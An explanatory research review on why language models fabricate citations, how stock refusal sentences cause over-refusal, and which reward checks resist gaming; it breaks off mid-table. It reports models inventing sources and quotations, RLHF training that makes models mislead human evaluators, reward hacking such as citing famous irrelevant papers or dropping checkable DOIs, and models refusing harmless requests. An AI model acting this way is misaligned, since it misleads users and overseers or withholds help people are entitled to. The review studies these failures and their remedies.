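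Fabricated citations may instead result from instruction-following. A model that has learned to follow instructions will write two sources when asked for two, and if it can recall only one, it may make up the other. This could happen even if training never rewarded a fake reference. If this explanation is right, asking for sources should greatly increase fabrication, but only in models that have learned to follow instructions.

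More than one of these explanations can be true. Reward and obedience can lead a model to give a reference even when it lacks the knowledge to give a correct one.

Post-training could also reduce fabrication. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave far fewer citations per answer than the other models and had the lowest hallucination rates. The paper suggests their training may have taught them to cite only when confident.

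### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, combine missing knowledge with incentives. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can only memorise. For such facts they prove that, with high probability, a base model's error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

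where $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once, $|E|$ the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), $N$ the number of training examples, and $\delta$ a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. With plenty of data and a well-calibrated model, the last three terms are small. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share that appears once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the data leaves out altogether. References are probably similar, since nobody can work out an article's authors or page numbers from a general rule and many articles get few mentions.

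The proof does not imply that fabrication is inevitable after post-training, since a system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing raises its expected score however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

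They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering.

For citations, the argument also depends on whether the scorer checks that the reference exists. A guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but a guessed article title almost never belongs to a real paper, so a scorer that looked it up would give the guess almost no credit. Inventing a reference earns much credit only when the scorer does not check. This can happen even in tests of accuracy. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues say such a grader may occasionally accept a wrong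 bluff.

Benchmarks also influence models indirectly, through developers' choice of models and training methods that score well, rather than as training rewards. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same case in a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The argument shows that a model gains by guessing under these rules, but not how much fabrication comes from incentives and how much from ignorance.

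### Following models through post-training

Zain Naboulsi tried to separate the two in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, published in November 2026. He registered his hypotheses and analyses before querying any model. His 900 questions cover US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research, with 300 questions of each kind:

- *Known works* exist and are well indexed.
- *Obscure works* exist but have only 2 to 49 citations.
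- *Unanswerable questions* ask for a work that does not exist.

The models are twelve checkpoints from three families. Two families apply the Tülu 3 training recipe to Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the third is OLMo 2, at 13 billion. Each family has a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, a version after preference optimisation, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which makes 43,200 answers:

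- the question alone
- the question and a request for at least two academic citations
- the question and an invitation to admit uncertainty instead of guessing
- the question and a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, with no mention of sources

An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fabricated, so an answer without citations counted as clean. Each citation was first checked against databases, and an AI judge with web search reviewed those that the databases had not confirmed. Naboulsi later found that the database check had wrongly confirmed many citations, and had the judge review most of those too. The figures below include this correction unless marked "registered", which means they come from the original plan.

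On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage (registered: 4.5% to 49.8%). The next table covers all questions and prompts. The last line for each family is calculated from the study's counts.

| | Base | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 2 13B:** answers that cite | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
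| Answers with a fabrication | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| Fabrication among citing answers | 64% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| **Tülu 3 8B:** answers that cite | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| Fabrication among citing answers | 44% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| **Tülu 3 70B:** answers that cite | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Answers with a fabrication | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
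| Fabrication among citing answers | 49% | 43% | 48% | 48% |

Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use a reward to score the model's answers. This counts against the reward explanation but doesn't rule it out, because developers may have used a judge to select the training examples or taken them from a model already trained with rewards. Preference optimisation, where we would expect a preference for answers that look sourced to have an effect, added another 12 to 16 points. The last stage added almost nothing.

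In two of the three families, an answer that cited anything was about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after it. The rate stayed at 64% for OLMo 2 and went from 49% to 48% for the larger Tülu model. Post-training mainly made these models cite more often, and answers with fabrications increased in proportion. Only the smaller Tülu model became clearly worse, perhaps partly because its citing answers contained more citations after post-training, each of which could be fake. The comparison is rough because the base figures come from few answers (about 190 for OLMo 2) and the base models themselves determined which answers had citations.

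### Asking for sources

Naboulsi got his clearest result by changing only the prompt given to each model. Asking post-trained models for citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three base models, the same request lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8%. The two changes differ by 47.8 points (the registered figure is 33.5).

A request for sources may simply lead to longer answers, which have more room for citations. The prompt for three paragraphs controls for this. Among post-trained models, the estimated fabrication rate was 45.5% with that prompt and 73.8% with the request for citations, a difference of 28.4 points after rounding. These estimates weight the questions slightly differently from the 73.7% above. The difference was only 12.6 points in the registered analysis, because database errors caused more fabrications to be missed in the answers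 to the citation request. Both differences are well above the five points that Naboulsi, before seeing the data, had set as the minimum for attributing an effect to the request itself. Length still matters somewhat, since asking for paragraphs raised fabrication by about 11 points over the bare question.

The effect depended on the kind of question. These rates combine base and post-trained models:

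| Prompt | Known works | Obscure works | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 16.2% | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Two citations requested | 44.9% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Uncertainty invited | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Three paragraphs requested | 13.8% | 30.3% | 68.1% |

Asking for two citations increased fabrication most on questions about known works, where a model had the best chance of naming a real source. One likely reason is that a model may know the famous case in question but not a second source. The request raised citations per answer from 0.87 to 1.48, although the share of answers that cited anything hardly changed. On unanswerable questions, asking for three paragraphs produced more fabrication than asking for citations.

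Obedience to instructions explains these results at least as well as reward in training does. The control for length shows that the models responded to the mention of citations, but an obedient model would do the same. Inviting the models to admit uncertainty also supports the obedience explanation, since it cut fabrication from 29.4% to 8.2% on obscure works and from 55.0% to 13.9% on unanswerable questions. The invitation gave the models no new knowledge, so missing knowledge alone does not determine whether they invent a source.

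### The results against the hypothesis

Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, post-training did not raise fabrication most steeply on obscure works, where a model can't recall the source but has good reason to think that one exists. He compared the rise on obscure works with the rise on known works using an odds ratio, which was 1.09 per training stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). A ratio of 1 would mean that the two rises were equally steep.

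That null result was weak at first because the study used only twelve checkpoints instead of the planned 23, which gave it a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size it was designed to find. Naboulsi noticed the shortfall after seeing the result. He then committed to adding three checkpoints from the original list and stopping there, whatever they showed. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance of detection was 83%, and the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.86 to 1.01), which suggests that fabrication, if anything, rose less steeply on obscure works.

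The prediction was arguably a poor test of the reward explanation, though. A scorer that never looks up citations gives a fake the same reward whether the real work is famous, obscure or nonexistent. Such a reward should encourage fabrication generally, which is what happened. The failed prediction is evidence against the idea that models learn to fabricate selectively, where the incentive to do so is strongest, but not against the idea that a crude reward for citing leads to fabrication.

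The base models are also a poor baseline because they seldom cited anything. Their low fabrication rate therefore doesn't show that they avoid fabricating citations when they do cite. Asking them for citations made them cite even less. A base model is unlikely to treat such a request as an instruction.

One of the added checkpoints broke the pattern completely. Qwen2.5-72B is officially a base model, yet it behaved like the post-trained ones.

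| Base model | Question alone | Two citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi does not know why. If Qwen's training text contained many questions with helpful, sourced answers, the model could have learned to follow requests for citations before any official post-training, but nobody has established that this happened. With Qwen included, asking for citations no longer clearly lowered fabrication in base models. Fabrication in post-trained models still rose, from 35.2% to 74.9%, and the difference between the two groups shrank from 47.8 to 41.5 points.

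### A scorer that prefers more citations

Naboulsi also tested whether a simple preference model would favour the post-trained models. It used only four features of an answer: the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and the journal names each looked. It had no information on whether the cited works existed. After training on Tülu answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers, one from the base model and one from the final release, and chose the final release 86% of the time.

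When Naboulsi kept only the pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to chance. He concludes that the scorer rewards the number of citations and that a more scholarly appearance adds almost nothing. The evidence for the second claim is thin. Of the 904 pairs with equal counts, 856 were ties, and most of these were probably pairs in which neither answer cited anything, since the base model cited in only 5% of its answers. The scorer had almost no fake references to compare with real ones. It picked the post-trained answer in 38 of the 48 pairs that were not ties.

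Even the 86% is weaker evidence than it seems. The preference model was trained on answers split evenly between base and post-trained models, apparently with no human preferences or working reward model involved. The result therefore confirms that citation counts separate the two groups, and that a reward for citations would favour the group that fabricates more. It doesn't show whether the developers of these models used such a reward. The Search Arena votes are better evidence that human preferences could create one, because voters there tended to favour answers with more citations.

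### A probe inside one model

A model's internal activity might reveal whether it is inventing a reference. Naboulsi trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, on 4,026 true and false statements, then applied it to citations from the final 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The probe's score is how often it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, or a real citation above an invented one, so 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.947 on statements it had not seen, but this did not carry over to citations, where it scored 0.434, no better than probes trained on shuffled labels.

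A second probe, trained on citations and tested on citations from other questions, scored 0.886. Question difficulty did not explain this, because a probe trained to predict difficulty scored only 0.522.

Naboulsi rules out the reading that the model knows when it is making up a source. A probe can find a pattern that the model never uses. The pattern may also come from the wording of the reference, since the text-only classifier in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* did about as well on other models and data. Training a text-only classifier on the same citations would show whether the internal activity adds any information beyond the wording. The planned test on a 70-billion-parameter model never took place for lack of computing power, and the smaller model ran in compressed form.

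### How far to trust the fabrication rates

All the fabrication rates depend on the AI judge. In a first check, the databases and the judge together matched Naboulsi's own labels on 96% of 50 citations, compared with 46% for the databases alone. But 88% of those citations were real, so a judge that labeled every citation real would have scored 88%.

He then labelled 150 citations from the main experiment, choosing the sample to include more fabrications. Agreement with his labels was 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real". The judge was right in 43 of the 45 cases where it overruled the databases and called a citation real, and in 48 of the 60 where it called a citation fabricated. The databases did worst. Eight of the 20 citations they had confirmed were fabricated, which is why he made the correction.

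The judge also became stricter partway through. After the first 16,500 citations, the share it decided without reporting any checking rose from 1.6% to 12.9%, and the share it called fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%. Reported checking recovered after citation 24,000, but the share called fabricated stayed high. The mix of citations had hardly changed, so the shift must have come from the judge, for reasons Naboulsi could not find.

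A stricter judge makes every rate look worse, but it distorts a comparison only if it treats the two sides differently. There was no sign of this between training stages and no clear sign between prompts. One test did find a difference tied to how much checking the judge reported, but only for the prompt that invited uncertainty. The judge also reviewed 500 citations a second time, and the changes in its verdicts did not differ detectably between prompts, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. The direction of the main results is therefore much more secure than figures such as 56.7%.

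Naboulsi labelled every citation in these checks without seeing the judge's verdicts. No one else labelled them, so it is unknown how often another expert would have disagreed. The judge had no access to the case-law database and may have accepted real case names with the wrong volume or page. It also had no verdict for misgrounded citations, so the study provides no evidence about them.

### Training that misleads human readers

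*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides other evidence for the reward explanation. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote code. People then had three minutes to judge whether a reading answer was correct, or ten minutes to judge a program.

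| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong work approved before | Wrong work approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after training, but correctness barely changed. The reading model tended to invent evidence both before and after this training, but did so more persuasively afterward. In one case it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator gave the statistics as a reason to agree. Wen and colleagues did not ask for citations, but a fake quotation serves the same purpose as a fake citation.

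*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) challenged these results. Its main objection is that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not distinguish true arguments from false ones. The model in training was given only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and instead learned to sound correct.

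The critics repeated the training with general preferences, but showed both models the full passage, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore seems fragile and dependent on missing information. The critics repeated only one of the three settings and did not include human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off about a third of the prompts, which is a milder version of the same flaw.

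Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Their paper doesn't explain this, and the size of its effects is a poor guide to training in which the reward model is given the evidence. But for citations, the flawed set-up may be more realistic. A reward model given only an answer and its list of references is much like one scoring an argument about a passage it wasn't given. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training improves accuracy when the reward model can check the evidence, but may improve only persuasiveness otherwise.

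### The experiment that would decide it

To find out whether reward causes fabrication, someone would have to change the citation reward during training and leave everything else alone. Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment rewarded citation counts directly, but it had no comparison run without that reward. A better design would start from one supervised checkpoint and train several copies on the same prompts for the same number of steps:

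- one with an ordinary reward model, trained on people's preferences
- one with a reward model trained on the same kind of preferences, but only on pairs with equal numbers of citations
- one with the ordinary reward plus a bonus for every citation
- one with the ordinary reward plus a bonus for every citation that a lookup confirms

The first two copies would test ordinary post-training. If the copy with the ordinary reward model fabricated citations more often, even when nobody asked for sources, then a preference for citations in the training data would be at least partly responsible. If the two fabricated equally often and did so mainly when asked for sources, compliance with the request would be the better explanation. The copies with bonuses would show how strongly a model responds to a known reward, and whether checking that cited works exist removes fabricated citations or only makes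 the model cite less.

Each version would need several runs with different random seeds. The researchers would also have to report both how often the models cited sources and what share of the citations were fake, because a model that cites more will have more answers with at least one fabrication even if the share stays the same. Since most of the rise in Naboulsi's data came before any preference training, they should vary the supervised examples in the same way. They could train one copy on the usual answers and another on the same answers with every unverified citation removed.

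## What do stock refusal sentences in training data teach a model?

Stock refusal sentences in training data teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but also many harmless ones that sound alarming. In small experiments, models trained only on the explanation that normally follows the stock sentence refused far fewer harmless requests and gave little or no more help with harmful ones.

### How a safety example is built

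Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with suitable answers. These answers usually contain a stock refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale, such as that counterfeiting money is a crime. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, searched 2,163 safety answers and found that 1,922 (89%) opened with a refusal and then explained it.

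In supervised training, a model predicts the first word of a refusal from the request alone. If every training request containing "kill" gets a stock apology, the model can predict the apology from that word without recognizing harmful intent. A question about killing a frozen computer program contains the word without the intent, but ordinary training data may include few such questions. Reasons for refusing differ from one request to the next, so the model has to use more of the request to predict them.

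### Training on the explanation alone

Kim and Kim trained four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same and varied only the structure of the safety answers. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound harmful, such as asking how to blow up a balloon.

Llama 3.1 8B complied with 39% of the harmless XSTest requests after training on statement and rationale, and with 71% after training on the rationale alone. The same change raised compliance by 24 to 28 percentage points in the other three models. Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the MaliciousInstruct rate rose from 0% to 2%, so the loss of safety seems small but may not be zero.

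Length does not explain the difference. When Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal statement, Llama complied with 74% of the XSTest requests.

Some of this effect may come from how the judge counted refusals. For harmless requests, it counted any answer containing an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the requested help followed. One model apologised for being unable to play football and then gave tips on shooting a goal, which counted as a refusal. This rule penalises models that have learned to apologise. Kim and Kim found high agreement between the judge and human labels, but they checked only answers from a model trained on rationales alone.

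Another of their experiments suggests that the judge's rule is only part of the explanation. They put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every safety rationale, so there was no apology for the judge to count. Llama's compliance on XSTest still fell from 71% to 44%, and the other models' fell by 11 to 20 points. Apparently, even a friendly fixed opening can become a cue for a safety lecture.

Some of the gain may also come from flawed training examples. In one, the request was to describe what happens when a fork is microwaved for five minutes. The original answer declined to give instructions, then explained that the metal can spark and start a fire. Without the refusal, this is a correct answer to a harmless question. Kim and Kim do not report how many examples are like this.

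### Position, phrasing and detail

The other variations show which features of the answer matter. The table gives the share of XSTest requests that each model complied with.

| Safety answers in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement first | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Statement last | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
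| Statement first, 15 phrasings | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale only, request-specific | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

Moving the stock refusal sentence to the end helped all four models, probably because the model then writes an explanation specific to the request before it reaches that sentence.

Rationales that named the requested action helped more than generic ones. A specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal, while a generic one is that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. But compliance with MaliciousInstruct requests was slightly higher with specific rationales (5% to 8%) than with generic ones (2% to 5%).

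Varying the refusal statement worked less well. Kim and Kim wrote 15 versions, some formal and some sympathetic. These helped three models but had no effect on Gemma's XSTest results, and Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests rose from 1% to 10%.

### Which words trigger the refusal?

Kim and Kim tested whether single words can trigger refusals, using "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of each model on the same 256 harmful requests. For each version, the refusal statement appeared only in the roughly 51 training answers to requests containing one of the words. They then asked the models 50 harmless questions containing each word.

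After training on data that paired the refusal statement with "steal", Llama complied with 52% of the harmless "steal" questions, compared with 64% after training on rationales alone. For "shoot", compliance fell from 88% to 72%. Some differences amount to only a few questions, and compliance on "money" questions fell in every version of Llama. But the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance, because in all 20 combinations of model and word, the version trained to apologise for that word had the lowest compliance on it or tied for the lowest.

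Harmless phrases can also become refusal triggers. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training. It refused all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training that gave most of the weight to ordinary helpful answers. The 71% fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests so that they only loosely resembled the originals.

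### How far do the small experiments generalise?

Kim and Kim's main experiments use small models and very little data, but the effect persisted when they increased either. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 50% of XSTest requests after training on statement and rationale, and 75% after training on rationale alone. With 2,048 safety examples instead of 256, Llama 8B complied with 35% and 70%. Training on refusal statements with no rationale gave much worse results with more data, as compliance fell from 48% to 16%.

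Even the larger set is very small by commercial standards, and the experiments did not include the reinforcement learning that developers often add. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 85% of XSTest requests and 7% of AdvBench requests. The reason for this result is unclear because Meta's training data is not public, but a fuller training process can evidently avoid many of these false refusals.

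### Safety training concentrated in the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changed the first few words of an answer. Given 330 harmful requests, the assistant version of Llama 2 7B opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

The researchers measured how much this model's predictions for each successive word differed from those of its base version. The difference was large for the first few words and much smaller after that. A refusal opening was also enough to make the base model look safe. The base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot".

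An apologetic opening looks more effective than it is when a test includes only harmful requests. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tried one on both harmful and safe requests. The base model then refused safe requests too, including a question about stopping a Python process, so the opening did not help it decide when to refuse.

In Kim and Kim's experiments, training on refusal statements also had a strong effect on the first word. They used entropy to measure how evenly Llama spread its probability over possible first words; entropy is zero when one word is certain. On harmful requests, entropy was 0.04 after training on statement and rationale, and 1.11 after training on rationale alone. On XSTest, it was 0.25 with statements and 0.84 without them. When the model was trained with statements, its first word was therefore nearly certain, even for many harmless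 requests.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect of safety training is concentrated at the start of an answer. First, people who write training examples don't normally write an answer that starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal is rewarded for it, so training rarely corrects anything later in the answer. They call this a possible shortcut or "reward hacking scheme".

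Their remedy was to train on 256 artificial examples that start badly and then recover. This extended the effect of safety training much further into the answer and barely reduced the model's general usefulness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages also extended the effect further into the answer. Its method suppressed unsafe text about three times as much as standard preference training, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

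### Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately

Reinforcement learning can also reduce false refusals by changing what earns a reward. In June 2026, Kim and Kumar, in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, did this for a small model that reasons before it answers. On harmful requests, they scored the reasoning $z$ and the final answer $y$ separately:

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min(m(z),\ 0.3), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - m(y)$$

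Here $m$ is the highest harm score that OpenAI's moderation tool gives the text. The model earns a limited reward for exploring a harmful reading of the request and a separate reward for a safe answer. The idea is that a model can better recognise a harmless request after considering what a harmful reading would involve. When the researchers added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole text, the reasoning kept becoming more harmful, and answers to harmless requests became less helpful.

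On harmless requests, the reward averaged two scores, one from a general reward model and one from GPT-5 mini, which judged whether the model had refused. The judge's instructions define a refusal by "phrases such as" an apology followed by "I can't do that". On their severity scale, a direct answer gets 1, a partial refusal with a useful alternative gets 2, and a refusal that scolds the user or blocks even safe related requests gets 5.

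The definition still relies heavily on wording. A model could drop the stock phrase and still be unhelpful, and the general reward model would have to detect this. On harmful requests, a bare "I'm sorry, I can't" should earn almost the full reward for the answer, because it contains nothing harmful.

Kim and Kumar report a single score that combines the share of harmful requests handled safely, $s$, with the share of harmless requests not refused, $c$:

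$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}}$$

The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930. It scored 0.892 when training rewarded only the answer, and 0.910 when the two rewards were added. These gains are modest, and one-sided models can still score fairly high under this formula. A model that refused everything would score 0.71. Each score comes from a model made by averaging four training runs, so the results do not show how much single runs vary.

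### Judging the output instead of the request

OpenAI changed its safety training in a different way for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem using two versions of a question about setting off fireworks. Both asked for the same technical details, but one sounded more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutral version in full and flatly refused the other.

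The new training judges whether the answer is safe, rather than whether the model correctly refused. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a bare refusal is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness of 0.1. It earns 0.1. A refusal that gives a reason and suggests a safe alternative might have a helpfulness of 0.6 and earn 0.6. A seriously dangerous answer earns 0 however helpful it is. A stock sentence alone is therefore no longer enough for a high reward.

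Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. People rated answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair: output-centred training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
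| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

The remaining mistakes also tended to be less serious. On prompts related to biological risks, an AI judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many ways besides the training method, so the matched pair is better evidence about that method. In that pair, automated grading on about 9,000 prompts showed safer answers when the user's intent was unclear, but slightly less safe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity.

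In the automated grading, helpfulness on malicious requests also rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which scores a flat refusal 1 and safety advice 2. The human ratings are more convincing because reviewers chose between whole answers, but OpenAI ran both evaluations on its own models.

### The case for explicit refusals

An explicit refusal makes it clear to users that the model has declined. Someone who asks how to do something and reads only that it is illegal may not know whether the model has declined or misunderstood. A partial answer can be worse if the model does not mention what it has left out, because the reader may think the answer is complete.

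OpenAI's policy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, still calls for a courteous refusal when a user states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. GPT-5's answer to the fireworks question opens with "Sorry", lists what it will not provide, and then suggests safer steps. *ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly argues for keeping the refusal and adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

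Explicit refusals are also easier to audit. A phrase list can count them with almost no effort, but it would miss most refusals that gave only a rationale. An AI judge biased towards apologies might rate those refusals as less safe than they are.

Developers can keep the stock refusal sentence and still reduce false refusals. Kim and Kim put it last and got about 40% to 85% of the improvement on XSTest that came from removing it. Developers can also add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones to the training data. Xue and colleagues kept the refusals and compared adding 248 such requests with adding about 22,000 general ones. Their Llama model refused 21% of ordinary user questions after training with the similar requests, and 57% after training with the general ones. The share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark, but the researchers identified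 refusals by keywords, so some of those answers may have been harmless.

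## Which checks are harder to pass with an empty marker?

The more of the target property a check tests, the harder it is to pass with an empty marker, and training against such checks has produced real improvements. But every check tried so far has left some easier way to score well. For example, models rewarded for citing works that exist can cite irrelevant ones, and models rewarded for writing supported sentences can copy sentences from their sources.

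### Rewarding references that exist

The simplest remedy is to look each reference up during training and penalise the model if nothing matches. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, did this in a course project at Stanford. He trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on up to 1,479 questions about COVID-19. The model had no search tool, so it had to recall its references from memory. A program searched for each one in CrossRef and OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and accepted it if the title and the other details were close enough to a record. The reward was

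$$R = \frac{V - 2F}{V + F} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{S}$$

where $V$ is the number of references the program accepted, $F$ the number it rejected, and $k$ the number of sentences without a citation out of $S$. An answer with no references scored −1.

Goyal tested the model on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each. After 750 training steps, the share of references that failed the lookup had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number that passed had risen from 168 to 287. The share of answers in which every reference failed had fallen from 39% to 28%. Further training made these results slightly worse. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a failure rate of 68.5% without this training, so using a larger model helped more than the training did.

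The trained model also cited famous papers more often, whether or not they were relevant. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. When asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Those papers exist, so they counted as good references under the reward.

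Some of the improvement may come from leaving out details that the program could check. The share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%. The program rejected any reference whose DOI led to a different title, so a real paper with a wrong DOI would fail but could pass with no DOI. Goyal sees the drop as more careful citing, which is fair because a wrong DOI misleads readers, but that isn't the same as remembering more real papers. Removing the DOIs from the untrained model's references and checking them again would show how much of the improvement came from leaving DOIs out.

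The reward also has a loophole, because the model would have scored higher by citing nothing. If we ignore the small term for uncited sentences, an answer scores above −1 only if more than a third of its references pass. The average score was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. The model probably kept citing because it rarely or never wrote an answer without references, so GRPO had few or no such answers to reinforce.

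Goyal looked for six signs of reward hacking, including repeated references and sentences stuffed with citations, and found none. But one of the two tests he considers most decisive is weak, because it compares the number of references only in answers with a positive reward, and about four of the 160 answers after training had a positive reward. Each model also had only one random seed, and the significance test treats the 160 answers as independent although they came from 40 questions.

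Developers can also rule out invented works by design. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed. The model could search an index and had to answer with a paper from the results. It earned 1 point for choosing the paper the author had cited and 0 for any other. Training on 350 passages raised its accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. This reward is harder to earn with a famous but irrelevant paper because the check compares the model's answer with the author's choice. The check can therefore be used only where somebody has already chosen a source.

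### Rewarding sources that support the claim

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, rewarded support directly. They trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers, then attaches the identifier of a retrieved snippet to each claim. Their citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar{F} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent retrieved. To calculate $\bar{F}$, an AI judge gives each claim a recall score $r$ of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. It also gives a precision score $p$ of 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 if not. (ALCE's citation recall and precision are stricter, since they give no half marks and relevance alone is not enough.) The two scores combine as

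$$f = \frac{2rp}{r + p}$$

or 0 if both are 0, and $\bar{F}$ is the average of $f$ over all claims. A claim without a citation gets full marks if the judge decides it needs none, and 0 if it needs one.

Suppose an answer makes four claims, each with one citation, and all four identifiers resolve.

| Cited snippet | Recall | Precision | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the whole claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |
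| Supports part of it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Is on the topic but does not support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
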